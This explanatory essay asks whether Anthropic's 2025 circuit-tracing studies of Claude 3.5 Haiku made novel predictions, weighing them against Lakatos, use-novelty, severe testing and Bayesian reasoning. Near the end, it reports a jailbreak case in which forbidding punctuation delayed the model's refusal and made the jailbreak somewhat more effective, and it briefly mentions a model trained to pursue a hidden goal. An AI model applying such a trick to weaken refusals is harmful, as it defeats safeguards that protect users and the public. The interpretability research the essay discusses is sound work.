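# Did the 2025 circuit-tracing case studies yield novel, confirmed predictions about language models?

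## What the circuit-tracing studies did

Circuit tracing is a method for working out the internal steps a language model takes between reading a text and producing the next word. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published its version of the method on 27 March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the procedure and tries it mostly on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

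Four of the mechanisms the studies reported concern everyday tasks. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, representations of possible rhyme words become active before the second line begins and influence that line's wording. When it names the capital of the state containing Dallas, it uses an intermediate representation of Texas to reach Austin, although a direct link from Dallas to Austin also contributes. When it gives the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, much of the computation uses components that the three languages share. When it adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the size of the sum while another computes its last digit, and the two results combine to give 95.

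Whether these results count as successful predictions is open to dispute. A researcher who looks inside a model, sees a pattern and describes it is explaining something already observed. Predicting the pattern before finding it is harder, and many philosophers of science give more credit for that. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) illustrates the difference with general relativity, which predicted that the Sun would bend starlight before Arthur Eddington's expedition observed the effect. If Einstein had tuned the theory to a deflection he already knew about, the agreement would have counted for less. The philosopher Imre Lakatos based a test of scientific progress on this distinction. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge research on the insides of neural networks, also uses a definition that requires valid explanations to yield testable predictions.

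The Anthropic papers are hard to classify because they combine exploration with testing. The researchers found mechanisms by examining the model, then altered it and checked whether it behaved as those mechanisms implied. How much credit the findings deserve depends on what people expected beforehand and whether the later checks could have failed.

### Tokens, layers and features

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters, and predicts the next one. It computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights until its predictions fit large amounts of real text. Nobody writes the steps between the input and the prediction, so researchers have to examine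 the trained model to find them.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It consists of a stack of layers. At each token position, a long list of numbers called the residual stream passes up through the stack, and the layers read from it and add to it. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at a single position, using many simple units called neurons.

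Suppose a model completes the prompt "The beekeeper opened the" with "hive". It makes this prediction at the last token, "the", so attention layers have to carry information about the beekeeper there from earlier in the prompt. MLP layers then help turn "beekeeper" and "opened" into a high score for "hive".

It is hard to follow a model's computation by listing the neurons that respond, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. A neuron active on "beekeeper" might also be active on French surnames and closing brackets. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and usually explain them by superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers have not settled how serious an obstacle this is. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning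 conference, reports that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as one popular learned substitute does, and that about a hundred of them are enough to control behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement.

Anthropic's researchers took the more common approach of replacing the neurons with features. A feature is a sparsely active unit, learned by an auxiliary model, that often corresponds to a concept a person can name. It may respond to one particular word or to something as general as a sentiment. Lindsey and colleagues compare features to the cells that early microscopes revealed, though they concede that cells are well defined and their notion of a feature is still fuzzy.

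### Building a readable stand-in for the model

The auxiliary model in both papers is a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. A transcoder learns to imitate an MLP layer. It receives the same input and has to produce the same output, but it must do so through features of which only a few are active at a time. (The better-known sparse autoencoder, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, learns to reproduce a model's activations, whereas a transcoder imitates the step from input to output.) In a CLT, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum over features from every layer up to that point:

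$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ stands for the activations of the features at layer $\ell'$, and the matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the learned weights that determine their effect at layer $\ell$. Training reduces both the squared error of these estimates and a penalty that grows as more features become active.

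The cross-layer design mainly serves to make the result shorter to read. With a separate transcoder for each layer, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out, training tends to relearn the same feature, so "beekeeping" would appear as a string of near-duplicates. A CLT can represent it once. On an analogy prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with single-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT. But if the original model strengthens a signal layer by layer, a CLT that skips those steps makes the computation look simpler than it is.

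The researchers trained a CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features in total, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so it did not capture a good part of what the MLP layers do.

The researchers replace all the MLP layers with the CLT to make a replacement model. Without correction, its errors accumulate from layer to layer. For the 18-layer research model, the best replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which the researchers had chosen to exclude easy cases. So for each prompt they study, they build a local replacement model with corrections specific to that prompt.

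The correction has two parts. First, the researchers run the original model on the prompt and record, at every layer and position, the gap between the true MLP output and the CLT's estimate. They add each gap back as an error node, which has effects but no interpretation and no traceable cause. If the CLT had never learned a feature for beekeeping, for example, the beekeeper's contribution to "hive" might come through error nodes and could not be traced back any further. Second, they freeze the attention patterns, which record the positions the model drew information from, and certain scaling factors at their values from the original run.

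With these corrections, the local replacement model reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly. It would do so even if the features were poor, because the error nodes make up any difference. Ameisen and colleagues state that the match does not show that the two models reach their output by the same mechanism. They call agreement between the two models' steps mechanistic faithfulness, and the researchers have to check it by experiment.

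Freezing the attention patterns simplifies the arithmetic, because the input to each feature becomes a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. But the local replacement model can then show only that information about the beekeeper reached the final "the", not why attention moved it there. Sometimes that missing explanation is the one that matters most. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Their method traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but it did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The research group OpenMOSS has since added interpretable attention components to the method, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such analyses, now supports them for one small open model.

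### From the graph to an experiment

An attribution graph is a diagram, for one prompt, of which features influenced which others and the output. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest output tokens. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target in the local replacement model. Suppose a "beekeeping" feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of strength 2 to a feature that promotes the word "hive". The edge between them then has a weight of 6. If an "opened" feature adds 2 and everything else together subtracts 1, the "hive" feature receives a total input of 7, and the graph accounts for all of it.

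Complete graphs are too big to read, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning algorithm scores each node by its direct and indirect influence on the output and removes those with low scores. At the default setting, this cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about a fifth. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, 55 nodes remained.

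Researchers then work by hand. They label each feature after reading samples of text in which it is active, and group features with similar roles on the prompt into a supernode. In the beekeeper example, one feature might respond to the word "beekeeper", another to honey production and a third to apiaries. All three raise the score of "hive", so a researcher would group them under the label "beekeeping". In a real case, the 18-layer model correctly abbreviated the made-up name "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features responded to "Digital" in different spellings and contexts, but only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues treated them as a unit. They also tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method covered the range of groupings they needed. They call the process somewhat subjective.

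The result is a sketch with a few boxes and arrows. For the beekeeper example, it might show two routes to the output. One runs from "beekeeping" to "hive". The other runs from "opened the" to a group of features that promote words for things that can be opened, including "door", "box" and "hive".

So far the sketch describes only the stand-in. To test whether it also holds for the original model, the researchers intervene on that model's internal activations, for instance by suppressing or adding a feature, and observe what the model then does. If the sketch is right, suppressing the beekeeping features should make "hive" less likely and let "door" overtake it, while the features for things one can open should stay about as active as before. If "hive" is still the most likely word, the sketch leaves out something important.

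Ameisen and colleagues ran this kind of test on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completed with "basketball" at 65% probability. Their graph showed one route from the athlete's name and another from the words "plays" and "sport". Suppressing either group of features had a large effect on the score for "basketball" and a comparatively small effect on the other group, as expected if the two routes were parallel. In the case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not change them to suit the results. The tests may still not have been demanding, because some of the agreement between graph and experiment follows automatically from the way the interventions work.

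### What the papers set out to do

Lindsey and colleagues wanted a microscope, an instrument that assumes as little as possible about what a model contains and so might reveal things its users did not expect. They say they were not trying to test a list of hypotheses. In their approach, researchers use attribution graphs to form hypotheses and then test them with interventions. They believe their case studies turned up mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they describe this as a subjective judgement and note that they neither preregistered hypotheses nor made a blinded comparison.

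*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) presents its case studies as "existence proofs", evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. The researchers suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but do not guarantee it. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the paper calls them a biased sample. Labour was one constraint, since analysing a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort, according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers. That summary is less guarded about scope and says that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead".

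A single attribution graph cannot support a general statement about how a model works. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint post of August 2025 with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, compare attribution graphs to execution traces, the logs of what a program did on one run. A graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but to learn how it adds any two numbers, researchers have to examine many related prompts or try the same idea on other models.

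Outsiders cannot repeat the interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic does not release the model's weights. They can look for the same mechanisms in models with public weights, and Anthropic made this easier in May 2025 with the software it announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*. By the time of the August post, several groups had implemented the method themselves, and Neuronpedia users had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs, mostly on models much smaller than Haiku.

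## Choosing the standard: what counts as a novel prediction

The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged a line of research by whether it leads people to facts they did not expect. He proposed this test in "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes" (in Lakatos and Musgrave, eds., *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, 1970) to repair the account of Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific if some possible observation would refute it. Lakatos objected that even good theories always conflict with some observations. Newton's theory of gravitation did so from the start, and his followers were right to keep working on it. So a failed prediction cannot by itself show that a line of research has gone wrong.

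### Lakatos's test

Lakatos judged research programmes, each a series of theories that share a hard core and a heuristic for developing them. The hard core is the set of assumptions that the programme's members keep even when a result goes against them. For Newtonians, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Lakatos called the other assumptions, which members are free to change, the protective belt. These auxiliary hypotheses include how many bodies the solar system contains and how much the atmosphere bends light. If a planet strays from its predicted path, it follows only that some assumption in the core or the belt is false. Newtonians blamed the belt and looked for an unknown body pulling on the planet or a fault in the measurements.

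The heuristic is a rough plan for what to build next. Newton started with a single planet, treated as a point, orbiting a fixed sun. He knew this was wrong, because by his own third law the planet must also pull on the sun, so he had both revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, gave the bodies size and spin, and let the planets attract one another. He made hardly any of these changes because an observation had contradicted the model. He foresaw most of them when he drew up his first model, and Lakatos took this as the sign of a real research programme, as opposed to a series of guesses patched after each failure.

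Members of a programme who may protect its core and postpone its anomalies could defend it indefinitely, so Lakatos required each new theory in the series to predict some previously unexpected fact. A series that does this is theoretically progressive. It is also empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true, and only a change of theory that meets both conditions counts as a progressive problemshift. A programme degenerates when its theories predict nothing new or when their new predictions keep failing. The theory of radiation that Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed in 1924 was theoretically but not empirically progressive, because it made new predictions and experiments refuted all of them.

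The standard example of success is Halley's comet. Edmond Halley used Newtonian mechanics to work out the comet's long elliptical orbit from observations of part of its path, then forecast its return. The comet came back as he had predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) points out that an astronomer before Newton might have noticed a comet returning at regular intervals, but could not have predicted the time and place so precisely. Halley's forecast is close to an ideal prediction because he stated it in advance, he derived it from the hard core of the programme, the rival astronomies could not match it, and anyone who watched the sky could check it.

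Lakatos's opposite example was Marxism. He said Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrialised society, and came up with an explanation only after it broke out in Russia. Philosophers call this accommodation, which means fitting a theory to a result that is already known.

A prediction also has to do more than extend a known pattern to another similar case. Lakatos wrote that a new fact has to be "improbable or even impossible in the light of previous knowledge". He gave no credit to someone who sees one white swan, concludes that all swans are white, and predicts another white swan. Similarly, if a model gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, predicting that it also gets from Houston to Austin that way would not count as novel.

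### When is a fact new?

Halley's forecast was novel in every sense that philosophers have proposed. Whether other predictions count as novel depends on which sense one picks.

The simplest standard is temporal novelty: nobody knew the predicted fact when the prediction was made. Popper and Lakatos both used this standard at first. Dates are easy to check, and a theorist cannot have adjusted a theory to fit a result that nobody knew yet. But the standard can exclude strong evidence. Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, moves around the Sun slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known this for decades when Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it in 1915. Physicists still count it among the best evidence for the theory, yet by the temporal standard it gives the theory no support. It would have given strong support if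 astronomers had only measured the orbit after 1915, and it seems odd for a theory's support to depend on the date of a measurement.

Elie Zahar and John Worrall, two of Lakatos's younger colleagues, proposed use-novelty instead. A fact is use-novel if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, whether or not anyone already knew it. Zahar held that Einstein had not built general relativity around Mercury's orbit, so the orbit could support the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reports the usual objection, raised by several philosophers, that this makes a theory's standing depend on what the theorist was thinking. A theorist who knows a result may also shape a theory to fit it without noticing.

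Worrall's later version avoids the biography by asking whether the theorist needed the fact. In his example, the core of the wave theory of light is that light is a wave, which doesn't specify the wavelength of each colour. A physicist can calculate the wavelength of sodium light by shining it through two slits and measuring the spacing of the bright and dark fringes. The completed theory then fits the fringes, but it would have fitted a different spacing too, with a different wavelength filled in. So the fringes support this wavelength on the assumption that light is a wave, but they don't support the assumption itself. If the completed theory then gives the right pattern for a one-slit experiment without further adjustment, that result supports the core as well.

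Researchers use the prompt under study to determine which features are active in an attribution graph, how strongly they connect, which ones belong together and what to call them. The graph's match with the model's output on that prompt therefore doesn't count as a novel prediction. An experiment comes closer to testing one if the researchers did not need its outcome to draw the graph.

Alan Musgrave, Lakatos's co-editor, proposed in 1974 that a fact is novel for a theory if it does not follow from the best theory already available. By this standard, Mercury's orbit is novel for general relativity because it did not follow from Newton's theory. The proposal suits the way scientists work, since they usually have to choose between theories, and a fact that both entail cannot help them choose. Its weakness is that the order in which theories appear matters again. If two theories explain the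 same fact equally well and neither needed adjusting, the later one gets no credit, even though it passed an equally hard test.

Lakatos relaxed the standard further. Johann Balmer had found a formula for the spectral lines of hydrogen long before Bohr's model of the atom implied it. In the Lakatos and Musgrave volume, Lakatos argues that Bohr's result was still a new fact, because Bohr predicted a pattern in the electron's energy levels, while Balmer had described only a pattern in the lines. But Lakatos gave Bohr this credit only because Bohr's programme went on to many other successes, which made its picture of the atom trustworthy enough to reinterpret old data. Without that condition, every account of a language model's inner steps would count as novel, even if it only explained abilities already known by 2025, such as rhyming and adding. Circuit tracing had no comparable record when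 Anthropic published its case studies.

Use-novelty is therefore the minimum standard for the four findings. Temporal novelty is also worth recording, because readers can check publication dates but mostly can't check the researchers' reasoning. Musgrave's comparison helps in judging how much weight a successful prediction deserves.

### Severe and easy tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks that people who ask for a novel prediction really want a severe test, one that a hypothesis would be unlikely to pass if it were false. Novelty and severity often go together, but one can occur without the other.

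Mayo's example of severity without novelty is a class of students who have taken an exam. Someone adds up their scores, divides by the number of students and hypothesizes that the result is the class average. The hypothesis is not use-novel, because it comes straight from the data, but it could hardly have fitted the data if it were false. Mayo's point is that this procedure guarantees a fit whatever the scores are, but the test would be worthless only if a fit were guaranteed whether or not the hypothesis was true.

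The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a case in which the data did mislead. Researchers compared many infant experiences, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting and adjustment to school. With so many pairs to compare, some were bound to correlate by chance. An investigator who looked for strong correlations and then wrote a hypothesis about each would have reported matches that were likely to turn up anyway.

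Circuit tracing is closer to the infant study than to the class average. Researchers choose by hand which features to group, and the published cases come from prompts on which the method worked well. This process would probably produce some plausible explanations even if the method were mediocre. The strength of the evidence depends on what the researchers did with an explanation once they had it.

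Severity also helps in judging failed tests. When astronomers measured the bending of starlight in 1919, one set of results from Sobral, Brazil, seemed to contradict Einstein. They discarded it, saying the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo defends the decision, arguing that the claim about the mirror had itself passed a severe test. Robert Hudson argues that there was reason at the time to doubt that claim. A circuit-tracing researcher faces the same choice when an intervention does not have the expected effect. The proposed mechanism may be wrong, or the transcoder may have missed a feature. It is fair to blame the transcoder only if there is independent evidence that it missed one.

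### Does prediction count for more than accommodation?

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, uses "predictivist thesis" for the view that evidence supports a theory less strongly if people already knew the evidence when they proposed the theory. Leibniz, Whewell, Peirce and Popper all held some form of it. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impress the ignorant but should not impress scientists. John Maynard Keynes had a more useful objection. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for believing it, and that this reason supports the hypothesis, while the date of the proposal adds no support.

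Maher's best-known argument for the thesis is about a coin. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all hundred results before the first toss and is right about the first 99. Nearly everyone would trust the second person more about the hundredth toss, because 99 correct guesses suggest a reliable method of forecasting. Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 results alternate between tails and heads. People would then trust the two about equally, since anyone can see the pattern. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall denies that Maher found any scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters.

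Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), explain when the order is informative. Real measurements contain random error. A theory with many adjustable parameters can follow the errors as well as the underlying pattern, and it will then do badly on new data. This is overfitting. Statisticians have a way of allowing for it, due to Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates the predictive accuracy of a model $M$ as

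$$\log P(\text{data} \mid L(M)) - k,$$

where $L(M)$ is the version of the model that fits the data best and $k$ is the number of parameters one can adjust. Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor proposes a theory on the basis of part of it and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees everything before she proposes hers. If the Akaike scores of both theories are available, it makes no difference who predicted what. If they are not, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and Annie offers no such evidence.

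Readers of the circuit-tracing papers cannot calculate the score, because nobody knows what $k$ is for a diagram that people distilled by hand from a much larger graph. A prediction that the researchers made before they saw the result is one of the few signs that they did not tailor the diagram to the case.

In *The Paradox of Predictivism* (2008), Barnes focuses on how scientists endorse a theory rather than how they build it. For him, what matters is whether a scientist was willing to publicly give the theory a high probability without relying on the fact in question. If the fact then turns out as predicted, the success also supports the background beliefs that made the scientist confident. In his extreme example, a psychic makes a long, precise list of predictions about a stranger's life and all of them come true, which would give us some reason to believe even in clairvoyance. In circuit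 tracing, the background beliefs are a general picture of how models compute, and a successful forecast would support that picture more than a description would.

*State of the field* (2013), a review of this debate, brings up scientists who falsely claim to have predicted a result. People regard this as a kind of fraud, which would be hard to explain if predicting a result were worth no more than accommodating one already known. Historical cases give mixed support. Stephen Brush, a historian whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argues that the timing of the starlight result made little difference to how physicists judged general relativity, but he thinks successful predictions did help Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table.

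The modest version of the thesis seems right. A prediction is good evidence that nobody fudged the theory to fit the results, but it carries no extra weight just for being a prediction. That evidence matters most where outsiders cannot check for fudging directly.

### How much a surprise is worth

Bayes's theorem shows why a prediction has to be risky to be worth much. Take the model from the earlier example that completes "The beekeeper opened the" with "hive". Suppose researchers have found a group of features active on that prompt, and their hypothesis $H$ is that these features represent beekeeping in general. The alternative is that the features respond only to the word "beekeeper". Before any experiment the two seem equally likely, so $P(H) = 0.5$. After a result $E$, the probability of the hypothesis becomes

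$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \lnot H)\,P(\lnot H)}.$$

In one experiment the researchers suppress the features on the original prompt and "hive" becomes less likely. They would expect this with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true. But features that respond only to the word "beekeeper" could easily have the same effect, so give the result a probability of 0.6 if the hypothesis is false. Then

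$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5} = 0.6.$$

In another experiment they suppress the same features on the prompt "She put on her veil, lit the smoker and opened the", which never uses the word. The hypothesis again gives a drop in "hive" a probability of 0.9. If the features respond only to "beekeeper", they should be inactive here and suppressing them should do nothing, so the probability of a drop is perhaps 0.1. Now

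$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9.$$

Both predictions came true, and the hypothesis made both equally likely, but one raised a reader's confidence in the hypothesis from 50% to 60% and the other from 50% to 90%. The difference comes from how likely each result was if the hypothesis was false. It would take six independent successes of the easier kind to raise confidence as much as one of the harder kind, and six interventions that all rely on the same transcoder and the same labels are not independent.

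The formula contains no dates, which was Keynes's point. But known facts raise a difficulty. If people are already certain of $E$, its probability is 1 on either hypothesis, so it cannot favor either one, and Mercury's orbit would again not count as evidence. Colin Howson's answer is to use the probabilities people would assign if they didn't know $E$. For a circuit-tracing result, these are the probabilities well-informed people would have assigned before the graphs appeared. Any figure will be rough, but the difference between 0.6 and 0.1 is large enough to matter.

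### What is the hard core of circuit tracing?

Lakatos notes in a footnote that a hard core develops slowly, by trial and error. Researchers in a young field seldom write theirs down. The best place to look for this field's hard core is *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay in which Chris Olah and colleagues, who were then studying image-recognition networks, made three claims that they called speculative: features are the fundamental units of a neural network's computation, weights connect these features into circuits, and similar features and circuits recur across models. Olah later co-founded Anthropic.

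Treating these claims as a hard core helps explain how circuit-tracing researchers have behaved. When the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a sizeable reconstruction error, Anthropic's researchers attributed it to the transcoder rather than concluding that the model might not compute with features. The transcoder belongs to the protective belt, along with the decision to freeze attention patterns and the rules for pruning a graph. When it became clear that frozen attention hid important steps, OpenMOSS built interpretable components for attention too. The heuristic guiding this work is to build a readable substitute for any part of the model that nobody can read.

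Other reconstructions of the programme are possible. For instance, it is unclear whether a feature has to come from a learned auxiliary model. The finding that ordinary neurons describe a model's computation just as sparsely challenges the programme if it does, but fits within the programme if any sparse set of units counts. Lindsey and colleagues might also reject any such reconstruction, since they wanted an instrument that assumes as little as possible. Lakatos would have replied that observations always rest on some theory of how the instrument works, and an instrument that shows only features cannot reveal a computation that does not use them.

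A more serious worry is that the three claims in the core are too weak to predict much. They do not imply that a model plans its rhymes, since a model that improvised each line up to the last word would also have features and circuits. Lakatos knew of a related problem, the "tacking paradox", in which attaching an unrelated hypothesis that happens to be true can make any series of theories look progressive. He required the addition to have a closer connection with the rest than an "and". A true finding about planning that does not follow from the core is still a discovery, but it gives little support to the programme that produced it.

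The core's third claim does have risky consequences. If similar circuits recur across models, a mechanism found in Claude 3.5 Haiku should also appear in models that other companies trained, and outsiders can check whether it does.

### Applying the test to single findings

Applying Lakatos's test to four results from two papers may seem to misuse it. He called it a category mistake to describe a single theory as scientific. He required only that a programme's new predictions succeed now and then, and he wanted young programmes to be sheltered from established rivals for a while. He also thought that a programme can be judged only after a long time. The kinetic theory of heat lagged behind its rival for decades, until the explanation of Brownian motion in 1905 showed that what had looked like speculation about familiar facts was a discovery about atoms.

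But to judge a programme this way, one has to examine its predictions one at a time to find out which were new and which came true. In the Lakatos and Musgrave volume, Lakatos says that one may be able to see at once whether a theory predicts anything new, a claim he later qualifies, but that it can take years to establish whether its predictions succeed. He also accepted calling an individual theory an advance on the one before it, as long as one considers the series of theories they belong to.

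Each of the four findings can be judged individually as a prediction, but they cannot show whether circuit tracing as a whole is progressive or degenerating. Lakatos treated that as a matter of degree that could change over time. A later result may also raise the value of an earlier one, as happened with the kinetic theory.

Five questions put the standard into a form that one can use on each finding.

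1. What exactly is the claim? A headline finding, such as "the model plans its rhyme", is the mechanism a case study reports. It implies an intervention prediction about what will happen when researchers alter the same model, and a transfer prediction about other prompts, models or methods. Evidence for one of these may leave the others open.

2. Who stated it before looking? A dated forecast by anyone will do, including a researcher with no connection to Anthropic. Without one, the finding may still be use-novel if the researchers did not need the result in order to arrive at the claim.

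3. Did it follow from the hard core? Halley's forecast followed from Newton's laws. If a finding and its opposite would fit equally well with the idea that models compute with features and circuits, its success is no credit to that idea.

4. How likely was it on earlier evidence? This is the figure that was 0.6 in one beekeeper experiment and 0.1 in the other. Earlier studies of other models may have made a result so probable that finding it again was a small step.

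5. Who tested it, and by what different means? A second team that uses the same kind of transcoder may repeat the first team's mistakes. A team that reaches the same mechanism with a method that does not depend on transcoders has given it a harder test.

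## Dating the claims: what was expected before the graphs were drawn

The claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes includes several claims made at different times, some of which may be predictions even if the others are not. Researchers saw a pattern in a graph, worked out what should happen if they interfered with it, and published the result. Other people could then ask whether the same thing happens in other models.

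### Three layers of claim

The table gives one intervention prediction and one transfer prediction for each headline finding.

| Headline finding | Intervention prediction | Transfer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The model considers possible rhymes before it starts the line | If researchers suppress the features for the likeliest rhyme, the line ends in a different word | Other companies' models also form candidate rhymes before the line begins |
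| The model gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas | If researchers replace the Texas features with California features, the answer becomes Sacramento | Other models also represent the state before they name its capital |
| English, French and Chinese share features for "small" and "opposite" | If researchers replace "small" with "hot" in the shared features, the answer becomes the word for "cold" in each language | The sharing extends to other languages and other models |
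| One pathway estimates a sum while another finds its last digit | If researchers disrupt the last-digit pathway, the answer has the wrong last digit but about the right size | Another method finds the same division of labour in another model |

The headline finding is usually an explanation fitted to data the researchers had already seen. To draw the Dallas graph, they ran the prompt, looked at the active features and labelled some of them "Texas". If those features had been about the Dallas Cowboys, they would have drawn a different graph that fitted just as well. Lindsey and colleagues introduce the case by asking whether the model takes two steps or recalls a memorised answer, but they do not record which they expected.

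In the California experiment, by contrast, the researchers replaced the Texas features on the Dallas prompt with California features from a separate prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". They had not needed that answer to draw the Dallas graph. If the model had simply memorised "Austin" as the reply to this question, it would probably still have said "Austin". The result is therefore use-novel, like the one-slit pattern in Worrall's example, even though the diagram behind it came from data the researchers had already seen.

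This success makes the main finding more credible, but the finding itself was still not predicted. Similarly, if a doctor diagnoses an illness from a patient's symptoms and then correctly predicts the result of a blood test, the result confirms the diagnosis, but the doctor did not predict the symptoms.

Some predictions drawn from a graph can be tested without access to the model's internals. Another case study in the paper concerns a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. The model started to comply and refused only when it began a new sentence, and the graph linked the refusal to features that respond to sentence boundaries. Lindsey and colleagues reasoned that a model told not to use punctuation would take longer to refuse. They tried it, found that the jailbreak became somewhat more effective, and published one example. The evidence is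 weak because they give no success rate, but without the graph they would have had little reason to make this prediction about a new prompt.

### What the researchers put on record

The graphs, labels and intervention results all became public on the day Anthropic published the two papers, so outsiders cannot tell from publication dates which came first. They have to rely on the researchers' own account.

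That account is not supported by preregistered hypotheses or a blinded comparison. Preregistration means writing down a prediction and the planned test, in a form others can check, before running the test. A blinded comparison might have asked colleagues who had not seen the graphs to guess each mechanism. Either would have been better evidence than the researchers' memory of what they expected, which is unreliable because people tend to find a result obvious once they know it. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, recommends preregistration for this reason and notes that AI research venues do not require it, so Anthropic's researchers were following the normal practice of their field.

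The researchers make two statements about the order of their work. The first is that they fixed labels and groupings before measuring the effects of interventions, but this does not cover their other choices. In the state-capital experiments, some swaps needed a stronger injection than others before the answer changed, which suggests that the researchers adjusted the strength until it did. A record made in advance would also have fixed the strength, or at least the range they were willing to try.

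Second, Lindsey and colleagues say they "endeavored" to run validation experiments only after they had identified a case as interesting. If they kept to this, they picked cases because the graphs looked informative, before they knew whether the interventions would work. The paper includes a failed experiment, which suggests that they did not simply drop awkward results. They had found features that seemed to mark a name as unknown and push the model towards declining to answer. According to their graphs, strengthening those features on a question about Michael Jordan should have made the model refuse. They raised the features to 20 times the reference level, and the model still answered "basketball" with 99% probability. They say such failures were uncommon across their case studies but do not give a count.

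The effect of selection is harder to assess, because the published cases come from the quarter or so of prompts on which the method worked. These cases can still show that a mechanism exists. If an intervention confirmed what a readable graph implied, the mechanism operates on that prompt, even if finding the graph required trying four prompts. But a few good cases can't establish how often Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme, because the other three-quarters of prompts might include some where the model did not plan and others where the method could not reveal what the model did.

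The paper lists the circumstances in which the method tends to fail: prompts of more than about a hundred tokens, long chains of internal reasoning, obscure names, answers that copy a word from earlier in the text, and questions about why a model did *not* do something. This list limits the possible explanations when a later test fails. Someone who looks for planned rhymes in a short, ordinary couplet and finds none cannot attribute the failure to the length of the prompt, though an incomplete transcoder could still explain it, since even the published graphs contain large contributions from error nodes.

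Lindsey and colleagues avoid predicting that their findings will transfer to other cases. They write that their results are "only claims about specific examples". This is an honest way to report a handful of hand-picked cases, but it earns little credit by Lakatos's standard, because a claim about one couplet cannot be refuted by another couplet. The riskier claims are in Anthropic's summary for general readers, which describes planning as something Claude does in general, and in the older idea that similar circuits recur across models.

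### Does surprise count as prediction?

The paper has a list of high-level mechanisms that its researchers did not expect. It has three entries.

- They began the poetry study looking for improvisation and did not think of planning until they saw it.
- They assumed that a model trained to pursue a hidden goal would represent the goal only where it was relevant, and found that it did so all the time.
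- They did not expect the overall structure of the addition circuits, the range of contexts in which the model reuses them, or the way it stores intermediate sums.

The list covers two of the four findings, planning and addition, but not the route through Texas. A second list, of details that would have been hard to guess, mentions the state-capital case. The researchers had not foreseen that the model would need separate features for saying the name of a capital, and a search for two-step reasoning alone might have missed the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The features shared between languages are on neither list.

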